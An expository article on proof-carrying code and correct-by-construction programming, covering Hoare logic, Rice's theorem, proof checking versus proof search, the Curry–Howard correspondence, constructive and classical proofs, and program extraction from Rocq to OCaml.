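# Proof-Carrying Code and Correct-by-Construction Programming

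## Specifications, proofs, and why checking is easier than finding

Correct-by-construction programming and proof-carrying code (PCC) use mathematical proof to show that software behaves as it should. Both start from a specification, a precise statement in logic of what a program must do or must never do. In correct-by-construction programming, the programmer derives the program from the specification and develops the proof of its correctness at the same time. In PCC, the supplier of a finished program, called the producer, attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the rules of the recipient, called the consumer. The consumer's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the consumer does not have to trust the producer.

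Both methods are practical only because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, for reasons that go back to the logic of the 1930s.

### A specification and a small program

The usual way of writing a specification comes from the computer scientist Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which appeared in 1969. Hoare wrote P {Q} R to mean that if the statement P is true before program Q starts, then the statement R is true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R is now known as the postcondition. Hoare's example is a program that divides one whole number, x, by another, y, by repeated subtraction:

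```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

In Hoare's division program, the remainder r starts at x and the quotient q starts at 0. While y is no larger than r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. If x is 17 and y is 5, r falls from 17 to 12, then 7, then 2, and q ends at 3. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y. It describes only the result, so a much faster division program could also satisfy it. The precondition is "true" because Hoare assumed nothing about the inputs except that they are non-negative whole numbers.

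A tester would run the program on 17 and 5, confirm that 17 = 2 + 5 × 3, and try some more pairs. Hoare wrote that programmers of the time normally tried a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believed that the program always worked. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to test them all.

A proof covers all values of x and y at once. The equation x = r + y × q is true before the loop begins, because r is x and q is 0. Each pass through the loop subtracts y from r and adds y to y × q, so their sum does not change and the equation stays true after any number of passes. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, which means that r < y. Together, the equation and r < y are the whole postcondition. No step depends on the particular values of x and y. The proof also depends little on the machine,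 because Hoare's arithmetic axioms hold for the finite range of non-negative integers in a real computer, whatever the size of that range, and under each of three ways of treating a result too large to fit.

When y is 0, subtracting it from r changes nothing, so the loop runs forever. The specification still counts as satisfied, because Hoare's notation covers only runs that finish, and here there are none. Hoare noted that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates. To prove termination here, one adds the precondition y > 0 and a separate argument that r shrinks on every pass and so eventually falls below y.

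### Formal proofs and proof assistants

The argument about the loop is an ordinary mathematical proof, which relies on the reader to fill in small steps. A formal proof includes every step. It is a finite list of lines in a fixed symbolic language, where each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a short list of rules.

Hoare's formal proof about the division program has twelve lines, each with its justification beside it. One line uses the axiom for assignment, under which anything that must be true of r after the instruction `r := x` must be true of x before it. To ensure that x = r + y × 0 afterwards, one replaces r with x and requires x = x + y × 0 beforehand. Someone who has never heard of division can check this line, because checking it only requires comparing the symbols with a pattern. A machine can check it too because, as Hoare noticed, it is easy to test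 whether text fits such a pattern.

Hoare also called formal proofs "excessively tedious", and few people would write long ones by hand. People instead use a proof assistant, software that helps them state a theorem and build a formal proof of it. The user gives fairly large instructions, such as "argue by induction on the length of this list", and the assistant works out the detailed steps. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who verifies compilers, traces the history of these tools from Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967, through Coq (now called Rocq) in 1984 and Isabelle in 1986 to the more recent Lean.

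The part of a proof assistant that searches for steps and fills in details can be large and complicated. Its mistakes do no harm, because a separate and much smaller part, the kernel, checks the finished proof and rejects it if it is wrong. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes that system's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type and its proof is a program of that type.

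*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) explains why provers are so much larger than checkers. Results of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing imply that no prover of bounded size is general enough, so developers keep adding features to handle the next class of theorems. A checker doesn't need these additions. Appel and colleagues built a checker for proofs about machine code with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted text, more than half of which define the processor and what counts as safe. Checkers can still have bugs, which is one reason programmers have written several versions of Lean's proof-checking kernel in different languages.

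### Rice's theorem and the way around it

No tool can correctly decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification, so the consumer cannot use such a tool in place of proofs. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved, in plain terms, that no procedure can correctly decide a non-trivial behavioural property for every program. A behavioural property concerns what a program does when it runs, not how its text looks, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

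This is because such a tool would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose the tool could tell, for every program, whether it divides correctly for all x and all y above 0. Given any program A and an input for it, we can write a program T that simulates A on that input, discards the result, and then divides x by y. T divides correctly if A stops, but never reaches the division if A runs forever, so the tool's answer about T would reveal whether A stops. Turing had already shown that no procedure can determine this for every program and input. The same argument applies to safety. If we replace the division with a write to forbidden memory, T is safe exactly when A never stops.

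Rice's theorem applies only to a procedure that must give the right answer about every program, so it does not rule out program verification. Rice immediately added that special methods will exist for particular functions. The producer has an easier task because it has to prove things about only one program, and it can change that program if the proof is difficult. Suppose a program reads from an address that it has calculated in some intricate way, and the producer cannot prove that the address is always permitted. The producer can insert a check that stops the program if the address is outside the permitted range. The proof can then rely on the check instead of the calculation. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), which presented PCC to operating-system designers, mentions that inserting such checks can simplify proofs but makes the program somewhat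 slower. The paper's own examples did not need them.

The consumer rejects any program that comes without a valid proof. It checks whether a given text is a correct proof of a given formula, so it doesn't have to determine how the program will behave. Rice's theorem does not apply to this check because the result depends only on the symbols in the proof and the formula.

A consumer that runs only programs with a valid safety proof will reject some safe ones. Often the producer has just failed to find a proof, but in other cases none exists. If every safe program had a proof of its safety, a machine could search for that proof and, in parallel, run the program on one input after another to look for a violation. One of the two searches would always end, so the machine could decide whether any program is safe, which is impossible. For a consumer worried about hostile code, rejecting a safe program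 is the better error, since it causes some inconvenience, while running an unsafe one may do much more harm.

### Finding and checking

A question that no procedure can decide may still have answers that are easy to check. Cook explains in *The P versus NP Problem* that many undecidable problems, including the halting problem, have a checking relation, which is a mechanical test that takes a question and a proposed piece of evidence. Every question whose answer is yes has some evidence that passes the test. If a program stops after 40 million steps, the number 40 million is the evidence. Anyone can run the program for that many steps and see that it stops, but nobody has a general way to learn the number in advance.

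Proofs are also easier to check than to find. In the 1930s Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no algorithm can decide whether a given mathematical statement is provable. A machine can still go through all possible texts in order of length and check whether each one proves the statement. It will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever. While it is still running, an onlooker can't tell whether it will ever find one.

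It follows that a short theorem may need an extremely long proof. If there were a computable limit on the length of a provable statement's shortest proof, given the length of the statement, a machine could decide provability by checking every text up to that limit. Since no machine can decide provability, there is no such limit. Checking takes little time only relative to the length of the proof, and the length of the theorem doesn't indicate how long the proof will be.

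In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis takes one line to state: every non-trivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½. The proof is 17,374,215 lines of Lean, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Mathematicians had gone more than 150 years without finding a proof, and Alpöge's search took about six weeks. One independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in a little over 3. A third checker reached its limit on computing steps in five of the 175,187 files and accepted them after the mathematician running it raised the limit. Some steps of a formal proof need a lot of calculation, so checking time is not exactly proportional to the number of lines.

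Alpöge told reporters that the proof would be far too long in print for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, certified it in a day. In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they vouch separately for "both the statement and the proof". They do so because a kernel confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, and people have to make sure that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The same holds for programs. Appel and colleagues say that the adversary may supply only the proof, while the axioms and the statement of the theorem must come from a source the consumer trusts.

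Formal proofs are also longer than the proofs people write for each other. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, guesses that the factor is very large in that field and that this is why so few of the field's theorems exist in Lean. A large factor adds work for the checker, but it adds more for whoever writes the proof.

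Setting a maximum length for a proof makes the search for it finite. Whether a computer can always do that search quickly is a form of the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Searching for a proof within a given length belongs to NP because a computer can check a formal proof in polynomial time. Cook writes that if P equalled NP, a computer could find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

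Many of them also used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in NP about satisfying logical formulas, takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n) for n variables, as Aaronson (2026) reported. We can therefore no longer safely say that this kind of search must take exponential time. P versus NP remains open because the new running time is still not polynomial, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* also notes. The practical gain is small, because √log n is only between 3 and 4 for ten thousand variables.

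For most of the history of program verification, people had to find the proofs themselves. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* puts the proof of CompCert, a verified C compiler, at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, and that of seL4, a verified operating-system core, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. In Necula and Lee's system, the code consumer needed 1 to 3 milliseconds to check the proof that came with a small network program, but they still named generating proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use of their method.

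### Two routes to a program with a proof

Correct-by-construction programming goes from the proof to the program. The producer writes a specification and proves constructively that every permitted input has a suitable output. Such a proof contains a method for producing the output, which software extracts as a program. Alternatively, the producer turns the specification into a program by small steps, each of which preserves everything the previous version required. Either way, the producer must work with proofs from the beginning and cannot simply reuse an existing program. The consumer checks the proof and must trust the process that turned it into running code. In proof-carrying code (PCC), the producer can start with any finished program, even hand-tuned assembly, but must then prove a formula computed from that code. The consumer has more to prepare, because it must publish its safety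 policy in advance, compute the formula itself from the code it receives, and check the attached proof against it. The proof usually establishes a more modest property, for instance that the code touches only the memory it is allowed to touch, and not that its answers are right.

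## How a constructive proof contains a program

Constructive mathematics accepts a proof that something exists only if the proof includes a method for producing it. Other proofs can show that a thing exists without finding it, which is little help to anyone who wants a program. The constructive requirement goes back to the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who from 1907 questioned some of the usual laws of logic. Logicians call the logic without those laws intuitionistic, and the ordinary logic of mathematics classical.

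### What counts as a proof

In the 1920s and 1930s Arend Heyting and Andrey Kolmogorov worked out what Brouwer's view means for each logical word. Their account, the Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov interpretation, explains a statement by what a proof of it must contain:

- A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, with an indication of which one.
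- A proof of "A implies B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "for every x, B(x)" is a method that turns any x into a proof of B(x).
- A proof of "there is an x with B(x)" is a particular x together with a proof of B(x).
- A proof of "not A" is a method that would turn any proof of A into a proof of something known to be false, such as 0 = 1.

In classical logic, "A or B" means only that A and B are not both false, so one can prove it without knowing which of them is true. Wadler (2015), in *Propositions as Types*, illustrates the difference with Gilbert and Sullivan's operetta *The Gondoliers*, in which Casilda learns that she is married to one of two gondoliers but that nobody can tell which. An intuitionist would reject the claim until someone had identified the husband. (He turns out to be a third man.)

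### Propositions as types

Each item on the list also describes something that programmers use. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of values, and a proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a value of type A and returns one of type B. The logician Haskell Curry noticed in 1934 that if we read the arrow in the function type A → B as "implies", every function has a provable proposition as its type, and every provable proposition of this kind is the type of some function. Howard (1969), in *The formulae-as-types notion of construction*, extended this to "and", "or", "for every" and arithmetic. Howard's notes circulated privately and did not appear in print until 1980. The match between logic and programming is now known as the Curry–Howard correspondence:

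| Logic | Programming |
|---|---|
| proposition | type |
| proof of the proposition | program of that type |
| A and B | pair of an A and a B, written A × B |
| A or B | an A or a B with a label for which, written A + B |
| A implies B | function from A to B, written A → B |
| a false proposition such as 0 = 1 | type with no values |
| for every x, B(x) | function whose result type depends on its input, written Π x. B(x) |
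| there is an x with B(x) | pair whose second type depends on its first value, written Σ x. B(x) |
| induction | recursion |
| simplifying a proof | running the program |

Wadler works through the proposition "if B and A, then A and B". To prove it, one assumes "B and A", takes the proof of A from it, takes the proof of B, and puts them together in the other order. The corresponding program takes a pair z and swaps its parts:

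```
swap(z) = (second(z), first(z))
```

Suppose someone has a proof x of A and a proof y of B, combines them into a proof (y, x) of "B and A", and then applies the theorem that "B and A" implies "A and B". This is a detour, because x and y can be combined directly into a proof (x, y) of "A and B". Removing the detour from the proof is the same operation as running `swap` on (y, x) to get (x, y).

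Induction matches recursion just as closely. To prove a property C of every whole number by induction, one needs a proof d of C(0) and a method e that turns any n and a proof of C(n) into a proof of C(n+1). Howard introduced a function R that combines them, with two rules for running it:

```
R(0, d, e)   = d
R(n+1, d, e) = e(n, R(n, d, e))
```

For input 3, R starts with the proof of C(0) and applies e three times, which gives a proof of C(3). A programmer would call this a simple recursive function.

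The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf built a full system on the correspondence, now called intuitionistic type theory. In *Constructive Mathematics and Computer Programming*, he recalls that his aim was at first purely philosophical, to clarify intuitionistic mathematics, but that the theory may equally well be viewed as a programming language. The same statement can be read as "a is a proof of the proposition A" or "a is a program for the problem A". The widely used proof assistants Rocq and Agda are based on variants of the theory.

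### Types that mention values

The propositions in a specification are usually about particular values, as in "7 is prime", so they need dependent types, which are types that mention values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016) gives the example of lists with exactly n entries, which form a different type for each n. A property such as "x is prime" becomes a family of types Prime(x), each containing the proofs that x is prime, so Prime(7) has values and Prime(8) is empty.

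With dependent types, one can write a whole specification as a type. Many specifications have the form "for every x there is a y with R(x, y)", where x is the input, y is the output and R is the relation they must satisfy. The corresponding type is

```
Π x : A. Σ y : B. R(x, y)
```

A value of this type is a function that takes an x of type A and returns a pair containing a y of type B and evidence that R(x, y) holds. The type checker would reject a function that returned a wrong y, because the function could not supply that evidence.

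We can also split such a function z into two:

```
f(x) = first(z(x))
e(x) = second(z(x))
```

Here f is an ordinary program from inputs to outputs, and e is a proof that its outputs are correct. Extraction keeps f and drops e. Martin-Löf uses this split as the worked example of the theory because, as a proposition, it is a form of the axiom of choice, which says that if every x has a suitable y, there is a function that picks one for each x. Constructive mathematicians often distrust that axiom in set theory, but in type theory it is a theorem with a short proof, since z already supplies a suitable y for each x.

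### Two proofs and two programs

The division problem that Hoare solved with a loop can also be put as a theorem. For every a and every b > 0, there are q and r such that a = b × q + r and r < b. As a type, it is

```
Π a : N. Π b : N. (b > 0) → Σ q : N. Σ r : N. (a = b × q + r) × (r < b)
```

where N is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards. A program of this type takes three inputs: a, b and a proof that b > 0. Nobody can call it with b = 0, because there is no proof of 0 > 0 to supply as the third.

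We can prove the theorem by fixing b and using induction on a. If a is 0, we take q = 0 and r = 0, because 0 = b × 0 + 0 and 0 < b. Now suppose we have q and r for some a, with a = b × q + r and r < b. There are two cases for a + 1. If r + 1 < b, we keep q and use r + 1 as the new remainder, since a + 1 = b × q + (r + 1). Otherwise r + 1 = b, so a + 1 = b × q + b = b × (q + 1) + 0. The new quotient is q + 1 and the new remainder is 0.

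Leaving out the evidence, we can read the program off line by line:

```
count(0, b)   = (0, 0)
count(a+1, b) = let (q, r) = count(a, b) in
                if r + 1 < b then (q, r + 1) else (q + 1, 0)
```

The first line is the case a = 0. The recursive call `count(a, b)` corresponds to the proof's assumption that we already have q and r for a, and the `if` distinguishes the two cases. That distinction relies on an "or", so a constructive proof must include a way to find out which case holds. This proof does, because for any two whole numbers we can calculate whether one is smaller than the other.

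To divide 17 by 5, `count` first works its way down to 0 and then builds up the answers for 0, 1, 2 and so on:

```
a        0      1      2      3      4      5      6    ...   15     16     17
(q, r) (0,0)  (0,1)  (0,2)  (0,3)  (0,4)  (1,0)  (1,1)  ... (3,0)  (3,1)  (3,2)
```

After 17 steps, the result is quotient 3 and remainder 2. The full output, including the proofs, is (3, (2, (s, t))), where s is a proof that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 and t is a proof that 2 < 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses the division theorem as an example, defines "x > y" as "there is a z with y + z + 1 = x". So t is itself a pair, consisting of the number 2 and a proof that 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

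We can also prove the theorem by repeated subtraction. Suppose that it holds for all numbers smaller than a. If a < b, then q = 0 and r = a will do. If a ≥ b, then a − b is smaller than a, because b > 0, so there are q and r with a − b = b × q + r and r < b. Adding b to both sides gives a = b × (q + 1) + r. The program is

```
subtract(a, b) = if a < b then (0, a)
                 else let (q, r) = subtract(a − b, b) in (q + 1, r)
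```

Given 17 and 5, the program calls itself with 17 replaced by 12, then 7, then 2. Since 2 is less than 5, the last call returns (0, 2), and the three waiting calls turn this into (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2). This recursive form of Hoare's loop gives the same answer with 3 subtractions instead of 17 steps.

The subtraction proof assumes the theorem for all smaller numbers, while ordinary induction assumes it only for the number just before. So we use ordinary induction on n to prove that the theorem holds for every a up to n. The resulting recursion on n could go through all 17 values, but it stops after three calls because, under Martin-Löf's rules for running programs, a recursive call runs only if its result is needed.

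Any proof of the theorem establishes that it is true, but how fast the program runs depends on which proof we use. Dividing a trillion by a million takes a trillion steps with `count` and a million with `subtract`, although when b is 1 they need equally many. A third proof gives a much faster program. It halves a, ignoring any remainder, and assumes the theorem for the half. Doubling the quotient and remainder for the half, and adding 1 to the remainder if a is odd, gives the answer for a unless the new remainder is b or more. In that case we subtract b from the remainder and add 1 to the quotient. This program is long division in binary, which needs at most 64 steps for a 64-bit number.

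### Where classical logic breaks the reading

Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, which states that "A or not A" is true for every proposition A. It follows that every program halts or does not halt. A constructive proof of this statement, however, would be a method that takes any program, determines whether it halts, and proves the answer. No such method exists, because it would decide the halting problem, which is undecidable.

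The American logician Stephen Kleene made this argument exact in 1945 with a definition called realizability, which replaces the informal word "method" with numbers that encode algorithms and data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic*, a number realizes "A or B" if it encodes a pair (f, g) where either f is 0 and g realizes A, or f is greater than 0 and g realizes B. A number realizes "for every x, B(x)" if it encodes an algorithm that turns each n into a number that realizes B(n). A number that realized "every program halts or does not" would therefore encode an algorithm that, given any program, returns a pair beginning with 0 if the program halts and with a positive number if it doesn't. No such algorithm exists, and David Nelson proved in 1947 that every theorem of intuitionistic arithmetic has a realizer, so intuitionistic arithmetic cannot prove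 the statement.

Excluded middle can also prove that a number exists without giving any clue to its value. Miquel (2011), in *Existential witness extraction in classical realizability and via a negative translation*, considers the statement that there is an x such that either x = 1 and C is true, or x = 0 and C is false. Classically this is obvious for any C. One of Miquel's examples is the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis has since been proved, so x is 1, but the classical proof of the existence statement did not help find that value. If C is the statement that P equals NP, we still don't know x.

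In intuitionistic logic, we can prove that "A or not A" cannot be false for any A, but we have no general method for finding out which side holds. Such a method does exist for many statements. We can work through the cases to decide whether two numbers are equal, or whether some number below a million has a property that we can test. Brouwer complained that mathematicians had learned the law of excluded middle from finite situations like these and then applied it to infinite collections without justification.

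A proof assistant based on type theory can accept excluded middle as an axiom. The axiom is a constant of the right type with no rule for running it, so a program whose result depends on which side holds gets stuck there. In the division example, the program can still compute q and r if only the evidence, s and t, depends on the axiom. Martin-Löf wrote that unrestricted use of excluded middle would lead to programs "which you did not know how to execute".

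### What can be recovered from classical proofs

Many classical proofs contain a usable program, even though they rely on excluded middle. How much one can recover depends on the form of the statement being proved.

Given a proof in intuitionistic arithmetic that for every x there is a y with R(x, y), realizability provides an algorithm that finds such a y from x, however complicated R is. It also covers Markov's principle, a classical principle that is not provable in intuitionistic arithmetic. Suppose we can test whether any given n has some property, and it is impossible for every n to lack it. By Markov's principle, some n has the property. The corresponding algorithm tests 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds one. The argument that this search always ends uses Markov's principle itself, so someone who rejects the principle has no reason to accept the algorithm.

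For fully classical proofs, the main tool is a translation that Harvey Friedman published in 1978. It builds on an earlier translation by Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen, which turns any classical proof in arithmetic into an intuitionistic proof of a weaker theorem. The earlier translation replaces "there is an x with B(x)" with "it is not the case that B(x) fails for every x", so the intuitionistic proof may not yield a particular x.

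Friedman's trick gets the x back. Miquel explains it for a theorem of the form "there is an x with f(x) = 0", where f is a function that we can calculate. "Not A" means that A implies something false. Friedman replaced this false statement throughout by an arbitrary statement R, and the translated proof remains valid whatever R is. After some simplification, the proof establishes

```
(for every x, f(x) = 0 implies R) implies R
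```

Because R is arbitrary, we can choose it to be the theorem we want, "there is a y with f(y) = 0". The part in brackets then becomes "for every x, if f(x) = 0, there is a y with f(y) = 0". This is trivial, since y can be x, so R is true. Every step of this new proof is intuitionistic, so we can run it and get a y with f(y) = 0.

The same argument works when f has a second input, and therefore for every theorem of the form "for every x there is a y with f(x, y) = 0". If classical arithmetic proves such a theorem, so does intuitionistic arithmetic. The division theorem has this form because we can check by calculation whether a given q and r are right. The statement that a particular program halts on every input also has this form. If the part after "there is" contains another "for every", the translation changes that part too, and the trivial step may fail. This happens with "every program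 halts or does not", since no calculation confirms that a program will never halt.

For theorems of the right form, we could also skip the translation and try y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, because the classical proof guarantees that this search will succeed. But the search doesn't use the method in the classical proof. The translated proof keeps that method, which may be much faster.

In 2002, Ulrich Berger, Wilfried Buchholz and Helmut Schwichtenberg refined the translation to make it practical for extracting programs. Their version, which the proof assistant Minlog implements, takes the structure of each formula into account and relies on classes of formulas that a computer can recognise by their form. Some formulas outside these classes also have the properties that the method needs, and Schwichtenberg and Stanley Wainer asked for a useful description of all such formulas. *On the Limits of Recursive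 Characterizations in the Refined A-Translation* (Wiesnet, 2026) shows that, if classical arithmetic is consistent, then for each of the four properties no algorithm can recognise exactly the formulas that have it. As with Rice's theorem, developers can therefore extend the range of recognised formulas but cannot make it complete.

One can also run classical proofs directly. Timothy Griffin discovered in 1990 that a classical law has the same type as call/cc, an instruction in the programming language Scheme that saves the current point in a computation so that the program can return to it later. With call/cc, one can write a program for "p halts or p does not halt". It first answers that p does not halt. If a later part of the computation produces a number n and shows that p stops after n steps, the program jumps back to the saved point and answers instead that p halts, with n as evidence.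 This doesn't decide the halting problem, because the first answer may be wrong and nobody can tell whether it will be withdrawn. When the theorem is "there is an x with f(x) = 0", though, we can check the final answer by calculating f(x). Miquel shows that for such theorems Jean-Louis Krivine's method, which uses call/cc, amounts to the same thing as Friedman's, and argues that call/cc has advantages for implementation.

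### Why every function must terminate

A proof of "A implies B" has to turn every proof of A into a proof of B. A function that runs forever on some input doesn't do that, so it cannot count as a proof. If the language allowed such functions, one could prove anything with a single line:

```
anything : 0 = 1
anything = anything
```

To check a recursive definition, a type checker assumes that the name has its declared type and then checks that the right-hand side has that type too. A name declared with type 0 = 1 and defined as itself therefore passes, though as a proof it amounts to "0 = 1, because 0 = 1". The circularity can be harder to spot, as in a function defined by `bad(n) = bad(n+1)`, which would prove any property of every number, with each case relying on the next. If a checker accepted such definitions, any false specification would have a program of its type, and any unsafe program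 would have a safety proof.

Howard's system avoids this because it allows recursion only through R, which goes from n + 1 to n and stops at 0. Howard proved that every program in the system can be simplified until no rule applies, and that this makes the logic consistent. If there were a proof of 0 = 1, running it would produce a fully simplified proof of 0 = 1, and checking the possible forms shows that none exists. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so proving that all of its programs terminate requires stronger principles from outside the system.

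In a language with unrestricted recursion, such as Haskell, a program of the right type may still be useful. If it returns a pair with complete evidence, the evidence is valid, but the program might never return. The consumer would have to evaluate the evidence fully to be sure of it, whereas checking the type is enough in a language where every program terminates.

Because of this restriction, such a language cannot define some functions that a computer can calculate, such as its own interpreter. Suppose that we number all the programs that take a number and return a number, and that the language could define `run(k, n)`, the result of program k on input n. Then `d(n) = run(n, n) + 1` would also be a program in the language and would have some number k. By definition, `d(k)` is `run(k, k) + 1`. But `run(k, k)` is the result of program k on input k, which is `d(k)`, so `d(k)` would equal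 `d(k) + 1`.

Proof assistants cannot recognise every terminating function either, since that would again solve the halting problem. They typically accept a recursive function without a separate proof if each recursive call is on a visibly smaller part of the input, as when `count` goes from a + 1 to a. The call in `subtract` is on a − b, which isn't visibly a part of a, so the programmer has to prove that a − b is smaller than a. The proof depends on the assumption that b > 0, and Hoare's loop runs forever when b is 0.

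## From a proof to running code

The `subtract` program, written out in full, contains proofs about its inputs, recursive calls and results. A computer doesn't need these proofs to divide 17 by 5, so extraction removes them. Proofs and numbers are values in the same language, so the extraction software needs a way to distinguish them.

### Propositions and data

Rocq leaves that decision to whoever defines a type. A type in `Prop` is a proposition, and its values serve only as evidence. A type in `Set` contains data. Some logical words have a version in each. Letouzey's *Extraction in Coq* illustrates this with the comparison of two numbers. The statement a ≤ b ∨ b < a, where ∨ means "or", belongs to `Prop`, while {a ≤ b} + {b < a} belongs to `Set`. A value of either type has a label, left or right, and a proof of the inequality on that side. Extraction erases a value of the first type completely,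 but it erases only the proof from a value of the second type. The remaining label is an ordinary yes-or-no answer. "There is an x with P(x)" also has two versions. Extraction erases the `Prop` version completely, but keeps x from the `Set` version.

Erasing the proofs does not change which branches a program takes or what data it computes, because Rocq's type checker rejects any program that chooses between pieces of data by looking at a proof in `Prop`. For example, a program cannot return 1 if a proof of a ≤ b ∨ b < a is labelled left and 2 if it is labelled right. It has to use the `Set` version, whose label is kept after erasure. The checker makes an exception for propositions whose proofs can take at most one form, since there is then only one branch to take.

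Extraction also removes classical axioms. CompCert, a C compiler written mostly in Rocq, assumes the law of excluded middle as an axiom (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*). The axiom belongs to `Prop`, so the extracted compiler doesn't contain it.

### Division before and after erasure

Letouzey's version of the division theorem gives only the quotient: for every x and every y ≠ 0 there is a z with z × y ≤ x < (z + 1) × y. The proof by repeated subtraction is, in simplified notation, this program:

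```
div(x, a, y, p) =
  match compare(y, x) with
  | left h  → let (z, e) = div(x − y, a′, y, p) in (z + 1, e₁)
  | right h → (0, e₂)
```

Here p is a proof that y ≠ 0, and h is a proof that y ≤ x in the first case and that x < y in the second. In the first case, the recursive call returns a quotient z and a proof e that z is correct for x − y. The program uses e to build e₁, a proof that z + 1 is the correct quotient for x. In the second case, e₂ proves that the correct quotient is 0.

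Rocq's termination check would reject direct recursion on x − y, so the program recurses on the argument a instead. This argument is evidence that no infinite decreasing sequence of numbers starts at x. Given a proof that x − y < x, the program can take from a the part a′ that provides the same evidence for x − y.

Extraction to OCaml, a functional programming language, gives:

```
let rec div x y =
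  match le_lt_dec y x with
  | Left  -> S (div (minus x y) y)
  | Right -> O
```

Extraction removes the arguments a and p and all the proofs about the quotient, and it reduces the pair (z, e) to z. `O` is zero, `S` adds one, and `le_lt_dec` is the library's name for the comparison. Given 17 and 5, the program returns `S (S (S O))`, which is 3. The user can also set Rocq to use OCaml's true and false for the two labels, which turns the `match` into an `if`. Extraction can also produce Haskell or Scheme instead of OCaml.

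Letouzey warns that deleting every proof argument would be unsafe. In Rocq, `div 0 0` can be written without its third argument, a proof that 0 ≠ 0. The result is a function that never runs, because it needs a proof that doesn't exist. If extraction removed the proof parameter from `div`, `div 0 0` would become a complete call and subtract 0 from 0 forever. The extraction tool therefore replaces the incomplete call with `fun _ -> div 0 0`, which still takes one more argument.

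Dependent types cause a different problem, because OCaml's type system cannot describe some of the functions they allow. One example is Letouzey's `nSum`, whose first argument determines how many more it takes, so `nSum 2` adds three numbers and `nSum 2 3 8 5` is 16. Extraction inserts `Obj.magic`, which makes OCaml accept a value at any type. The safety of that part of the program then depends on Rocq's type checker and the extraction tool.

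Letouzey also describes an extracted program that was too slow to use. Researchers in Nijmegen had proved constructively in Coq that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root. Their proof contains a method for finding roots, but all attempts to compute approximate roots with the extracted program had failed. They had written the proof as mathematics, in many layers, and had not chosen between `Prop` and `Set` with a program in mind. CompCert did not have this problem because its programmers wrote its functions in a direct style from the beginning.

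### From Nuprl to a verified extractor

Robert Constable's group at Cornell University extracted programs from proofs in the 1980s with Nuprl, a proof assistant built on a form of Martin-Löf's type theory. Christine Paulin-Mohring introduced extraction for Coq in 1989. Early versions of Coq's extraction tool used Fω, a language whose types cannot mention values, as an intermediate language. Filliâtre and Letouzey record in *Extraction of programs in Objective Caml and Haskell* that Coq 7.0 replaced this step with a new mechanism. Letouzey describes it in his 2004 thesis, *Programmation fonctionnelle certifiée*, which Paulin-Mohring supervised. The new mechanism uses an untyped intermediate language and adds casts such as `Obj.magic` where OCaml needs them, so it can handle any Coq definition.

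Letouzey proved on paper that erasure preserves results, but the tool people ran was a separate program that made its own simplifications and had not been verified. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) recounts that even the paper proof had no machine-checked counterpart until the MetaCoq project, which describes Coq's type theory inside Coq. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) states the resulting theorem that if a well-typed program runs to a value, the erased program runs to an equivalent value.

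That theorem covers only the translation to an abstract language without types. In *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml*, Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau (2024) extend the proof almost to running code. OCaml has no formal specification, so they translate the erased program into Malfunction, a small language close to the one the OCaml compiler uses internally, and define precisely what Malfunction programs do. Arends (2025) describes their two main theorems in *Verified Extraction and Type-Checking for Coq in Coq*. The first applies to programs that produce first-order data, which is data containing no functions, such as a list of numbers. If such a program reduces to a value in Coq, its Malfunction version evaluates to the translation of that value. The second theorem guarantees that OCaml code can safely call an extracted function that takes and returns only first-order data, as long as the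 types match.

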